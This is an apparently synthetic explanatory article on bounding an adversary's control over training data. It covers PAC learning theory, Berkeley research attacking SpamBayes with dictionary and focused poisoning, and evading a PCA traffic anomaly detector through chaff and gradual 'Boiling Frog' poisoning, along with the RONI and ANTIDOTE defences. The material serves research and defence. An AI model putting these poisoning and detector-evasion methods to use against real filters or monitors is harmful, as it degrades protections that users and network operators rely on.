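# How Much Adversarial Control over Training Data a Learner Can Tolerate

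## What does it mean to bound an adversary's control over training data?

A machine learning system derives a rule from examples. A spam filter, for instance, learns a rule for sorting new mail from messages that people have labeled as spam or legitimate. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore change the rule without touching the software. Researchers call this data poisoning. It is a practical worry because many systems retrain on whatever data they receive, so a spammer writes part of the filter's next training set by sending mail.

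Most attackers control only part of the data a learner trains on. A spammer can add messages to an inbox but cannot delete the ones that colleagues and friends send. Someone who sends extra traffic through a network changes measurements that also depend on thousands of other users. To determine how much of this limited control a learner can tolerate before accurate learning becomes impossible, we first need to define exactly what success means when nobody interferes.

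### Learning from clean examples

A training set is a list of examples, each with an input and a label. In the two-label case, the learner tries to find a rule that correctly labels new inputs as positive or negative. In security work, "positive" usually means malicious, so for a spam filter, a false positive is a legitimate message sent to the spam folder and a false negative is spam that reaches the inbox.

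No learner can get far without assuming something about the rule it is looking for. The usual assumption is that the correct rule belongs to a known set of candidates, the concept class. The standard definition of success is then probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets it out as follows. Inputs come independently from some unknown distribution D, and an unknown rule c from the concept class labels them. The learner receives m such examples and outputs a rule h. The error of h is the probability that h and c disagree on a fresh input from D. A learner succeeds if, for every c in the class, every D, and every choice of ε and δ above zero, some number of examples is enough to give error at most ε with probability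 at least 1 − δ. (Computer scientists usually add a limit on running time.)

Thresholds on a line are the simplest useful case. Inputs are numbers, and the rule with threshold t calls x positive when x is at least t. A learner could use the smallest positive example in its sample as its threshold. That guess is never too low, so it errs only on inputs between t and the guess. For the error to exceed ε, all m examples must have missed a strip just above t that holds a fraction ε of the inputs, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.05, sixty examples bring this probability below 5 per cent.

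Richer classes need more examples. For a finite class H, Servedio gives a bound of (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) examples for any learner that outputs a rule in H with no mistakes on the sample. The proof adds up the chances that each rule with error above ε makes no mistakes on the sample. With twenty yes-or-no attributes, there are 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) rules of the form "all of these attributes present, all of those absent", but some 500 examples suffice for 5 per cent error (ε) with 95 per cent confidence (1 − δ).

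Thresholds on the real line form an infinite class, so the VC dimension, d, replaces the number of rules as the measure of the class's size. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. A threshold can give a single point either label, but no threshold can make the left of two points positive and the right one negative, so thresholds have d = 1. A class is PAC learnable exactly when d is finite, and the number of examples needed is then roughly proportional to d/ε.

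One false example can defeat the threshold learner above, because a positive label on a very small number moves its threshold below almost every other number. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is more robust. It picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. Suppose an adversary adds k false examples to n clean ones. The true rule disagrees with at most k examples in the combined set, so the rule that ERM picks does too. That rule therefore disagrees with at most k of the clean examples, so its error rate on the clean sample is at most k/n, for any concept class.

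ERM ordinarily assumes that future data will follow the same distribution as the training set, an assumption that *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) calls stationarity. Few mistakes on the training set imply a low error later only if this assumption holds. An adversary who edits the training set breaks it on purpose, and *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) treats coping with the broken assumption as the central problem of secure learning.

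### The game between defender and attacker

Security researchers describe the situation as a game. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, give the attacker two procedures, one for corrupting the training data and one for corrupting the data on which the defender later uses the rule. With the second one switched off, the game runs like this:

1. The defender fixes a learning algorithm.
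2. The attacker, who may know that algorithm, chooses a transformation of the training data.
3. Nature supplies a clean sample, the attacker's transformation changes it, and the algorithm learns a rule from the result.
4. The defender's score is the error of that rule on fresh, clean data.

Since the attacker moves second, a guarantee for the defender has to hold against every transformation the attacker might pick, including one tailored to the defender's algorithm. Scoring on clean data separates the harm caused by corrupted training data from the harm caused by disguising an input after training, which is a different problem with its own literature.

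Huang and colleagues classify attacks along three axes. The first is influence. A causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack only probes or evades a trained classifier. The second is the kind of harm. An integrity attack gets malicious items through as false negatives, an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless, and a privacy attack extracts confidential information from the learner. The third is specificity, which runs from a targeted attack on one input to an indiscriminate attack on a broad range of inputs. The 2006 version did not include privacy attacks, so it had two options on each axis and eight kinds of attack.

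Only causative attacks involve control over training data. For these attacks, how useful a bound on error is depends on the attacker's aim. In a spam filter, average error over clean inputs counts a lost business order the same as an advertisement that gets through, and it barely changes if the attacker causes a mistake on a single message. Barreno's version of the game has a cost function that can weight such outcomes differently. He generally assumes that the attacker gains what the defender loses.

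### Transformation classes

Bounding an adversary's control over training data means specifying which changes it can make. Let S be a sample of m labelled examples. A transformation is a map A that takes S to another sample, A(S). The transformation class T(b) is the set of all transformations available to an adversary with budget b. An adversary with a budget of zero can only leave the sample unchanged, and a larger budget allows every transformation that a smaller one does.

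A learner L tolerates T(b) at accuracy ε if, for every rule in the concept class, every distribution of inputs and every map A in T(b), the learned rule L(A(S)) has clean error at most ε with high probability once the sample size m is large enough. The error floor of T(b) is the value of ε below which no learner can tolerate T(b), however many examples it receives. The question of how much control is too much then becomes how fast the error floor rises with b.

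Huang and colleagues describe two ways of setting the budget. In their insertion model, the adversary crafts a small number of examples however he likes and adds them to the training set, or perhaps replaces existing examples with them. The budget is the control rate η, the fraction of the training set he controls. If he adds k examples to n clean ones, η is k/(n + k). This model suits spam, since a spammer can write anything but can send only a limited number of messages.

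In their alteration model, the adversary can alter any or all of the examples, but only by a limited amount. Formally, A(S) has as many examples as S, and either the distance between each input and its altered version is at most b, or these distances sum to at most b. Network monitoring fits this model. Each data point records the traffic in one slice of time, so the adversary cannot create new points, and he cannot fully control an existing one because it also includes other people's traffic.

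The two budgets are measured in different units, one as a share of examples and the other as a distance. Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* reports Berkeley case studies in which one attack used 1 per cent of a spam filter's training messages and another raised network traffic by 10 per cent. These percentages measure different quantities, so the traffic detector was not necessarily ten times as robust.

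Real attackers rarely fit either model exactly. Huang and colleagues point out that the sender of an email fully controls its content but not its route or arrival time, and has no control over the information that mail relays add. A model that allows the adversary "arbitrary" examples therefore gives him more power than a real attacker has. A proof that a learner succeeds under such a model also holds against weaker adversaries, but an impossibility proof may depend on a change to the data that no real attacker could make.

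Some limits concern which class of examples the adversary can influence. Outsiders can usually create only malicious items, and Huang and colleagues restrict their attackers accordingly. Users of a personal spam filter have no motive to mislabel their own mail and are hard to trick into filing spam as legitimate, but they might well file legitimate-looking text as spam if the message is scrambled and contains spam-like elements. Huang and colleagues therefore assumed that poisoned messages arrive with the spam label. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, notes that an insider might also relabel existing examples or insert points that correspond to no real message, and lists insider threats as an unexplored problem.

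What the attacker knows also limits the attack, because the corruption can depend only on information the attacker has. Huang and colleagues distinguish knowledge of the learning algorithm, of the features it uses and of the data. They generally assume the attacker knows the algorithm, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that security should not rely on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Data is easier to protect, but they warn that an attacker can often learn something about it, even if it is only the typical word frequencies of email. Nelson adds that an attacker who wants to approximate the learned rule may need only a similar dataset. Some of the theorems also depend on whether the adversary sees the actual sample before choosing how to corrupt it.

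### Where the question came from

The Berkeley group behind most of this vocabulary asked about limits from the start. The 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues included a small result of this kind, a lower bound on the work an attacker must do to manipulate a naive learning algorithm. Two years later, in *Open problems in the security of learning*, Barreno, Bartlett and colleagues (2008) proposed three broad research directions, in this order: bounds on adversarial influence, the value of different adversarial capabilities, and technologies for secure learning. They thought the bounds were important for understanding what an attacker can and cannot do to a learning system.

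Barreno's thesis of the same year is more specific about the budget. His threat model limits both the share of the training data under the attacker's control and the degree of that control. Barreno doubts that a learner could learn anything useful from data that the attacker controlled completely. He then explores "how much influence is required for the attacker to defeat the learning procedure". He cites a partial answer from Michael Kearns and Ming Li, who published a bound in 1993 on the fraction of arbitrarily corrupted data that a PAC learner can tolerate. Barreno lists their result under all four kinds of causative attack in his scheme because it does not depend on the attacker's goal, but he notes that not every learning system fits the PAC framework.

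In his closing chapter, he sets aside the fraction and calls for a general framework to measure how much effort an attack requires and how effective a defence is. He suggests robust statistics and online prediction as possible tools. He then considers what information the defender and the attacker can each hide, and how to measure its value.

Nelson's closing chapter, from 2010, comes closer to the idea of a transformation class. He discusses "contamination models" and says that an analyst must identify the one that fits the threat. He also recommends robust statistics, the branch of statistics that assumes some of the data comes from an unknown, possibly hostile source, and cites the breakdown point as a measure of robustness. The breakdown point of an estimate is the share of bad data needed to push it arbitrarily far off. A single extreme value can do this to an average, while a median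 can withstand bad values in up to about half the data. The breakdown point is effectively a tolerable control rate, but it describes one particular procedure, whereas an error floor applies to every possible learner.

The general question of how much control a learner can tolerate, and for which class of transformations, is a natural reading of the 2008 programme more than a problem stated in either thesis. It is not among the nineteen open questions that Nelson lists at the end of his, twelve of which come from his chapter on evading a trained classifier. The closest is whether a classifier that retrains on an attacker's queries will converge to the true boundary, and if so at what rate.

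### When no learner can succeed

An attack that defeats one algorithm might not defeat a better one. A simple test, known in statistics as Le Cam's two-point method, can rule out all algorithms at once.

Suppose two rules in the concept class disagree on a fraction Δ of the clean inputs, and the adversary has a legal transformation for each rule that gives the corrupted samples the same distribution whichever rule is true. The learner's output then cannot depend on which rule is true. On each input where the rules disagree, any label the learner gives is wrong under one of them. Its expected errors in the two cases therefore add up to at least Δ, so in one case the expected error is at least Δ/2. More data does not help as long as the adversary can still make the distributions match for larger samples. If the two distributions instead differ by τ in total variation (a distance between probability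 distributions that runs from 0 to 1), the expected errors still add up to at least Δ(1 − τ).

An example with two threshold rules shows how little this takes. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and the sample contains each of them once. The inputs 5 and 6 are positive under a threshold of 5 and negative under a threshold of 7. The two rules agree on every other input, so Δ is 0.2. Suppose also that the adversary can change one of the ten labels.

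| Input | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True threshold 5, clean labels | − | + | + | + |
| True threshold 7, clean labels | − | − | − | + |
| Either sample after one change | − | − | + | + |

The adversary relabels the 5 if the true threshold is 5, and the 6 if it is 7. Either way, the sample looks like error-free data from a threshold of 6, so any learner has an error of at least 0.1 in one of the two cases. A random sample of a thousand would contain about a hundred copies of each of these two inputs, so an adversary with slightly more than 10 per cent control could do the same thing.

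The adversary in this argument doesn't need to know the learning algorithm, so keeping the algorithm secret cannot lower any minimum error that the test establishes. This is a stronger reason than caution to follow Kerckhoffs' principle.

The control rate an adversary needs depends on the transformation class. An adversary who can only add examples must insert 5 and 6 labelled negative when the threshold is 5, and 5 and 6 labelled positive when it is 7. Both samples then have twelve examples, with contradictory labels at 5 and 6. The learner still cannot tell the two thresholds apart, but the adversary has now contributed two examples out of twelve, a control rate of about 17 per cent.

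Suppose next that the adversary can insert only positive examples, like the outsider in the spam model. He can no longer make thresholds of 5 and 7 look the same. When the true threshold is 7, the sample contains a negative 6, which he can't remove, and when it is 5, he can't insert one. The learner can therefore ignore the positive examples and place its threshold just above the largest negative one. Its error then goes to zero as the number of clean examples grows, however many positive examples he inserts. Barreno and colleagues suggested in 2006 that, as the adversary's control grows, the learner does best to ignore data that may be tainted. For thresholds and a one-sided adversary, this advice gives a complete defence.

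An adversary who alters inputs but not labels can also do harm. Suppose the adversary may move every input by up to one unit. In the first case, the true threshold is 5, and the clean data is half 4s labeled negative and half 5s labeled positive. In the second, the true threshold is 6, and the clean data is half 5s labeled negative and half 6s labeled positive. The adversary can make the two samples identical by adding one to every input in the first case and changing nothing in the second. Half of the clean inputs are 5s in both cases, but their correct label differs, so every learner has an expected error rate of at least 25 per cent on clean data in at least one case, even though no label is false.

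That last disguise works only because the learner is not given the distribution of the inputs. If it were given that they are spread evenly from 1 to 10, it could compute the threshold from the share of positive labels, which this adversary cannot change. Theorists call this easier setting fixed-distribution learning, because the learner's designer may assume one known distribution of inputs. The 2006 paper similarly argues, though less formally, that the more the defender knows about the distribution of the training data, the less room the adversary has to manipulate the learner.

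Finding a pair of confusable rules proves that there is an error floor, but failing to find one does not prove that learning is possible. No learner can succeed on a class with infinite VC dimension, even without an adversary, although a modest sample is enough to tell apart any two of its rules that differ substantially. The collapse of a working system also does not show that a confusable pair exists. The attack on the spam filter used only messages labelled as spam, and the same one-sided restriction left a well-chosen threshold learner unharmed. The attack's success at 1 per cent control shows only that this filter was vulnerable, and it takes a separate argument to show that every other filter would have failed as well.

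## How did small amounts of spam and network chaff defeat two working learners?

The spam filter in the Berkeley case studies was SpamBayes, an open-source program with more than 700,000 downloads. BogoFilter, the Thunderbird mail program and SpamAssassin used the same learning algorithm, although SpamAssassin combined it with hand-written rules. The traffic detector came from published research on internet backbones. Both learners did well on clean data, and each attack exploited the formula its target used to weigh evidence.

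### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each message into tokens: words, pieces of web addresses, parts of the header and other strings of characters. It records whether a token occurs in a message, but not how often. Let N_S and N_H be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) the numbers of each that contain the token w. The raw spam score of w is

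P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w)).

When the training set contains equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, this is simply the share of messages containing w that are spam. A token that has occurred only once, in a spam message, would get a raw score of 1, which is far too confident. The filter therefore mixes the raw score with a neutral prior x:

f(w) = (s · x + N(w) · P(w)) / (s + N(w)).

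N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w, and s is the strength of the prior. By default, x is 0.5 and s is 1, so the prior has the same weight as one training message.

SpamBayes judges a new message by the tokens whose scores are furthest from 0.5, using at most 150 and ignoring any with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the scores by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent significance tests. For n tokens, it computes −2 Σ ln f(w) and finds the probability S that a chi-squared variable with 2n degrees of freedom would exceed this number. S is close to 1 when the scores are high. The same calculation with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w) gives H, which is close to 1 when the scores are low. The message's overall score is (S + 1 − H)/2. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

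Suppose an inbox holds 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages. A rare word appears in 5 legitimate messages and no spam, while a common word appears in 2,000 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages. An attacker sends messages containing both words, and the filter trains on them as spam.

| Attack messages added | 0 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the rare word | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
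| Attacker's share of messages with the rare word | 0% | 67% | 95% |
| Score of the common word | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Attacker's share of messages with the common word | 0% | 0.4% | 4% |

A hundred attack messages make up 1 per cent of this training set but 95 per cent of the messages that contain the rare word, and the word's score depends only on the second share. Ten attack messages are enough to turn the word from evidence of legitimate mail into evidence of spam. Fisher's method then amplifies the change. If a message's only informative tokens are ten such words, the hundred attack messages move its overall score from almost exactly 0 to almost exactly 1.

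The prior was meant to stop the filter from relying too heavily on rare words, and it does block a simpler attack. Without it, any word that had appeared only in legitimate mail would score exactly 0, and a spammer could get a message through by including one such word. But the prior carries only as much weight as one message, so a hundred messages outweigh it.

### The dictionary attack

Huang and colleagues point out that word frequencies have a long tail, so most messages contain several rare words, even though any particular one is unlikely to appear in the next legitimate message. An attacker who can raise the scores of all rare words at once doesn't need to guess which ones will appear.

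In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues defeated a spam filter by filling each attack message with an entire vocabulary. They assumed that the attacker could write any message body but could not choose the headers. The attack messages are unsolicited mail from strangers, so a user who labels every message carefully will correctly mark them as spam, which is the label the attack needs.

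They also worked out that an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every possible token in the attack message. Adding a word to the attack doesn't change the score of any other word in it, and raising a word's score generally raises the score of messages that contain it. Nelson's thesis adds that this is optimal only for a simplified version of the problem that ignores the rule about using at most 150 tokens. No real message could hold every token, so the researchers simulated this attack and tested word lists as practical substitutes.

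For the main experiment, they trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the email archive of the company Enron. They then added attack messages and counted how much legitimate mail the filter labelled spam or unsure. They counted "unsure" as an error because a user who has to search through a folder of doubtful mail gains little from the filter. The thesis gives these results for 101 attack messages, about 1 per cent of the training set:

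| Contents of each attack message | Legitimate mail misfiled |
|---|---|
| Every possible token (simulated) | 96% |
| The 90,000 most frequent tokens in Usenet discussion groups | 37% |
| The 25,000 most frequent tokens in Usenet discussion groups | 19% |
| The 98,568 words of the Aspell English dictionary | 18% |

The 2008 paper reported 36 per cent for the larger Usenet list. The smaller Usenet list did as much damage as a dictionary four times its size because it includes the slang and misspellings found in real email. Knowing something about the victim's language can therefore make up for a shorter word list.

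These attacks used few messages but a lot of text. At 204 attack messages, or 2 per cent of the inbox, the Aspell attack contained seven times as many tokens as all the original training mail, and the attack with 25,000 Usenet tokens contained 1.8 times as many. An attacker with 2 per cent of the messages could therefore have written seven-eighths of the text. Rejecting very long messages would stop the attack in this form, and a limit of 5,000 tokens would exclude fewer than 1 per cent of the legitimate messages in the collection. Nelson doubts that this would be enough, partly because an attacker could split the dictionary across more, shorter messages. Splitting it would use up more of the attacker's message budget.

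Even so, 1 per cent of the messages should not have been enough to do this much damage. Empirical risk minimization would choose a filter that gets all 101 attack messages wrong over one that misfiles more than a third of 5,000 legitimate messages. SpamBayes, by contrast, computes each word's score separately, from the messages that contain that word, and doesn't check whether the resulting filter still sorts its training mail correctly.

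Nelson's thesis reproduces several emails his colleagues received that consisted of strings of rare words with no advertisement. He suspected they were attacks of this kind, but he had not seen enough of them to poison a large mail provider's filter.

### Attacks on chosen messages

The dictionary attack makes the whole filter useless, so that the victim turns it off and sees the spammer's advertisements. A focused attack tries to make the filter block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Each attack message contains only words the attacker expects in the target, such as the names of the competitor's products and employees. The messages can be of ordinary length, which makes them harder to spot.

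Nelson and colleagues first tested the focused attack in 2008 on 20 target messages, with an inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. The attacker had a one-half chance of guessing each word of the target. A hundred attack messages, about 2 per cent of the training set, caused the filter to misfile the target 32 per cent of the time. Nelson's thesis reports a larger test of 200 attacks with inboxes of 10,000 messages, in which the attacker knew exactly half the words of each target and every target had more than 100 tokens. There, 101 attack messages, about 1 per cent of the training set, caused the filter to misfile the target more than 90 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues also plot the average of 200 focused attacks but give the inbox size as 5,000.

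A focused attack slightly lowers the scores of words it leaves out, because each attack message increases N_S, the total amount of spam, without increasing N_S(w) for those words. Bad guesses therefore weaken the attack, but this effect is small compared with the rise in the scores of the words the attacker guesses correctly.

Both attacks rely on messages that the filter correctly learns as spam. Nelson also tested an attack that puts messages into the legitimate part of the training set. His "pseudospam" messages combined a particular spammer's typical headers with the text of ordinary mail, so a user might not mark them as spam. Training on them teaches the filter that those headers indicate legitimate mail. When the attacker controlled 1 per cent of the training set, more than 80 per cent of the spammer's later messages were not labelled spam, compared with about 10 per cent before the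 attack. He considered this attack less realistic than the other two because it depends on users making mistakes.

### Testing each message before training on it

The Berkeley group's simplest defence was to move the filter's two thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam might still score higher than legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half the data and used its scores on the other half to set new thresholds. The filter then never labelled legitimate mail as spam. But it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up only 1 per cent of the inbox, so the attack had done more than shift all the scores upward.

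A second defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures how much each message harms the filter. The defender trains one filter on a small sample of trusted mail and another on the same sample plus the candidate message, then compares the two on a quiz set of messages with known labels. If the candidate makes the filter substantially worse, the defender leaves that message out of the training set.

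In the thesis version of the test, the defender repeats this comparison on three pairs of samples, each with 100 training messages and 100 quiz messages. To set the cutoff, the defender measures the effects of 50 ordinary messages, then rejects any candidate whose effect is more than three standard deviations worse than their median. RONI rejected every dictionary message, whichever word list the message used, and about 3 per cent of harmless mail.

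Nelson measured the filter's accuracy with and without the RONI defence, using inboxes of about 1,000 messages. With no attack, RONI reduced the share of legitimate mail labelled correctly from 97 to 95 per cent but raised the share of spam labelled correctly from 80 to 87 per cent, apparently because training on some ordinary messages makes the filter less accurate. When simulated attack messages containing every token made up 1 per cent of the inbox, the filter labelled only 4.6 per cent of legitimate mail correctly without RONI and 95 per cent with it.

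The attacker sent the same messages in both cases, and the defender could still recover a good filter from the contaminated inbox by using RONI. Accurate filtering on this data was therefore possible despite the attacker's one per cent control, although SpamBayes could not tolerate that much when it trained on everything it received. But RONI started from a sample of clean mail, which a defender may not always have.

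Focused attacks mostly got past RONI. When the attacker knew every word of the target, the defence rejected only 25 per cent of the attack messages, and the filter still misfiled 79 per cent of the targets. The quiz set consists of mail the defender already has, but the attack targets a message that has not yet arrived. If the two share few words, the attack messages do not lower accuracy on the quiz set, so the defender has no reason to reject them.

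RONI also requires the defender to train several extra filters for every incoming message. It might reject the first examples of a new type of spam, since these can look more like the victim's legitimate mail than like older spam. The filter would then learn to recognize the new type more slowly.

### How a detector learns what normal traffic looks like

The second learner had to find unusual traffic in a backbone network, which carries data between a small number of large hubs. A flow is the traffic that enters at one hub and leaves at another. Operators want to detect events such as denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a victim with traffic, causing a sudden increase in one flow. But an operator usually measures only the total traffic on each link, and a link carries many flows at once.

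The Berkeley group used six months of 2004 data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 hubs and so 144 flows, counting traffic that enters and leaves at the same hub. The data covered 54 links: 30 between hubs, counting each direction separately, and an entry and an exit link for each hub. Each link was measured every five minutes, so a week of data forms a link traffic matrix, X, with 2,016 rows and 54 columns. If Q is the matrix of flow volumes and R records which links each flow crosses, then X = QRᵀ. A flood of size δ on one flow adds δ to every link on its route, so it moves the row of X for that interval in a direction fixed by the route.

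The detector, which Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed in 2004, looks for rows that have moved in unusual directions. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises data with many columns. PCA subtracts each column's mean, then finds the direction in which the data varies most, then the direction at right angles to the first in which it varies most, and so on. On Abilene, four directions accounted for most of the variation across the 54 links, because the daily rise and fall in traffic affects many links together.

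The detector treats these four directions as the normal subspace. It splits each new measurement into a part within this subspace and a residual outside it, and raises an alarm if the residual's squared length exceeds a threshold. When the training data is clean, a flood on almost any flow produces a large residual. Nelson measured how much the residual grows for each unit of traffic an attacker adds to a flow. For 99 per cent of flows, the median growth was at least one unit. The exceptions were the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, where an attacker might have succeeded without any poisoning.

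### Why chaff turns the subspace

An attacker who plans to flood a particular flow wants that flow's direction to fall within the normal subspace. PCA picks the directions along which the data varies most, so the attacker can add varying amounts of extra traffic, or chaff, to the flow during the training week. A constant amount would not rotate the subspace, because PCA subtracts the mean.

In a simplified case with two directions, suppose normal traffic varies along one with a standard deviation of 10 and the target flow varies independently along the other with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that keeps one component will pick the first direction, so a flood on the target flow appears in full in the residual. If the attacker adds chaff to the target flow that rises and falls one-for-one with the normal traffic, the variances become 100 and 101, and the covariance becomes 100. The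 main component then turns by about 45 degrees, and the detector treats about half of the flood's squared size as normal traffic.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues showed in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008) that an attacker who controls a single hub can do this to the real detector. Their most practical scheme, "Add-More-If-Bigger", requires the attacker to know only the current traffic on the link where they inject the chaff. In Nelson's later description, the attacker adds nothing while the traffic x is below a level α, usually the mean, and adds (x − α)^θ above it, where θ sets the strength of the attack. The chaff therefore arrives in bursts when the network is already busy. The attacker cannot remove or delay other people's traffic, so this is an example of the alteration model.

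The researchers trained the detector on one week of Abilene data and tested it on the next. Nelson chose two weeks in August 2004 when the unpoisoned detector missed the fewest attacks. The researchers poisoned one flow at a time, then simulated a flood on that flow in each of the 2,016 five-minute slots of the test week. With clean training data, the detector missed 3.67 per cent of the floods. When Add-More-If-Bigger chaff raised the mean traffic on the affected links by 10 per cent, it missed 28 per cent. In the 2008 paper, which used a slightly different chaff formula, the same increase in traffic raised the miss rate from 4 to 24 per cent.

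Nelson also simulated a better-informed attacker, who knew the past and future traffic on every link and could inject chaff anywhere in the network. This attacker did better, evading detection 38 per cent of the time with 10 per cent chaff and more than 90 per cent of the time with 30 per cent. No real attacker could have that much information, but the simulation helps show how far this kind of attack could go. In a simplified version of the optimisation problem, the best strategy was still to put all the chaff on the links of the target flow, so the realistic attacker was already injecting chaff in the right place and lacked only the information to time it perfectly.

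Changing the detector's settings didn't help much. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more floods but produces more false alarms, and with 20 per cent chaff the average trade-off between the two was close to that of random guessing. Rubinstein and colleagues also found that keeping more than four components didn't usefully protect the detector.

Huang and colleagues explain the difference between the two attacks by comparing the features that each learner used. SpamBayes has a practically unlimited number of features, but each one records only whether a word is present in a message. The attacker gains influence by using tens of thousands of words at once, most of which appear in very little of the clean data. The traffic detector has only 54 features, but each is a real number limited only by the capacity of the link. A few large values can outweigh many ordinary ones because PCA measures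 variance, and a value's contribution to variance grows with the square of its distance from the mean. Many of Abilene's smaller flows also carried almost nothing most of the time and then had sudden bursts, so bursts of chaff don't obviously stand out in the data.

### Poisoning over several weeks

An operator has to retrain the detector regularly because normal traffic patterns change. The researchers assumed that the operator retrains it weekly, after removing any measurements that the previous week's detector flagged. This filtering should limit the attack, since a sudden large amount of chaff would trigger alarms and never reach the training set.

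The attacker can get around this by starting with very little chaff and increasing it by a fixed percentage each week. Each week the detector retrains on slightly poisoned data, so it accepts slightly more chaff the following week. The group called this the Boiling Frog method. In the 2008 paper, an increase of 5 per cent a week gave the attacker a 50 per cent chance of evading detection after three weeks. Huang and colleagues compared weekly growth rates from 1 to 15 per cent and found that the faster schedules succeeded within a few weeks, while the slower ones took much longer but were harder to notice.

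So a limit on how much an attacker can change in one training period may not limit the total damage if each new model depends on the last one. The damage also depends heavily on how the defender uses old data. In earlier work, the Berkeley group studied a simpler anomaly detector that draws a sphere around the mean of past data. They found that when the detector kept all the old data, the number of points the attacker needed grew exponentially with the distance he wanted to move the sphere. But the detector also adapted more and more slowly to genuine changes.

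### ANTIDOTE

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) developed a defence that replaces variance with the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that is less sensitive to extreme values. The MAD is the median of the values' distances from their own median. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the standard deviation is about 1.6 and the MAD is 1. If the 5 becomes 100, the standard deviation rises to about 44, but the MAD is still 1.

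ANTIDOTE uses an existing algorithm, PCA-GRID, to search for the directions along which the data has the largest MAD. Unlike ordinary PCA, this problem has no quick exact solution, so the algorithm tries a grid of angles and gradually narrows the search. It centres the data on a form of median instead of the mean. ANTIDOTE also replaces the old alarm threshold, which assumed that residuals follow a normal distribution, because the real residuals had more extreme values than that. The new threshold comes from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted using the median and the MAD.

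ANTIDOTE was very slightly worse than ordinary PCA when trained on clean data, but it was already better with 5 per cent chaff, and its advantage grew with more chaff. For any given amount of chaff, attackers evaded ANTIDOTE about half as often as they evaded PCA. Nelson also checked for flows that ANTIDOTE protected badly despite this average. At 10 per cent chaff, PCA still did better on a few flows, but both methods detected floods on those flows almost perfectly.

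The attacker who knew all the traffic had the strongest attack against ordinary PCA but the weakest against ANTIDOTE. This result offers limited reassurance because the attack was optimised to increase variance, which ANTIDOTE no longer uses. The tests did not include an attacker who knew about the new defence, who would presumably target the MAD instead.

The theory behind the MAD doesn't settle how well such an attacker would do. The measure has a breakdown point of 50 per cent, the highest possible, which is a useful guarantee in the insertion model. But an attacker who adds chaff can change every measurement in the week, and the breakdown point doesn't measure how much harm that can do. The simplest scheme that Nelson tested comes close to this situation. It adds the same amount of chaff to about half the time slots, chosen at random, so the data splits into two groups of similar size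 and no method can easily tell which one is normal. This scheme worked about as well against ANTIDOTE as against ordinary PCA, although it did far less damage to either detector than the better-informed attacks had done to PCA.

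## What fraction of arbitrary corruption makes accurate learning impossible?

SpamBayes and the traffic detector show how badly two particular learners can fail. Proving a limit that applies to every possible learner requires an exact description of what the adversary may do. Theorists have used several such descriptions, called noise models, since the 1980s. In each model, a fraction η of the training examples is corrupted. The models differ in who picks those examples and how they can be changed.

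### Five models of noise

The mildest model is random label noise, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird defined in 1988. It has no adversary. Each label flips independently with probability η, and the inputs stay unchanged.

Valiant had already proposed a much harsher model, malicious noise, in 1985, a year after he introduced PAC learning. In this model, the adversary controls each example independently with probability η and can replace it with any input and label. Kearns and Li analyzed the model in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, assuming an adversary with unlimited computing power who knows the correct rule, the distribution of inputs and the learner's internal state. Because a PAC learner has to cope with any distribution of inputs, they thought it would be odd to assume that errors take a convenient form. A hardware fault, for example, can corrupt data in unpredictable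 ways.

A malicious adversary can't choose which examples he gets to corrupt. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz removed this restriction in *PAC learning with nasty noise* (2002). Their nasty adversary sees the whole clean sample first and then picks the examples to replace. In the version theorists now use, the number he may replace follows the same binomial distribution as in malicious noise, about ηm out of m examples.

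Two other models let the adversary change only labels. Nasty classification noise is nasty noise in which the adversary cannot alter inputs. In agnostic noise, the adversary must choose a labelling function before seeing any data. This function, which may be random, disagrees with the correct rule on at most a fraction η of the inputs and labels the whole training set.

| Model | Who picks the affected examples | What can change |
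|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Chance | Label |
| Agnostic noise | Adversary, before seeing the sample | Label |
| Nasty classification noise | Adversary, after seeing the sample | Label |
| Malicious noise | Chance | Input and label |
| Nasty noise | Adversary, after seeing the sample | Input and label |

A nasty adversary can imitate all the others, so any error floor for one of them also applies to him.

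### Why random flips leave no floor

Suppose a rule h is wrong on a fraction e of inputs. Where h is right, it disagrees with the training label only if chance flipped that label, which happens with probability η. Where h is wrong, it disagrees unless chance flipped the label, so the probability is 1 − η. Overall, h disagrees with a fraction

η(1 − e) + (1 − η)e = η + (1 − 2η)e

of the training labels. As long as η is below one half, this fraction increases with e. The correct rule therefore has the lowest expected disagreement, and ERM gets as close to it as we like if it has enough data.

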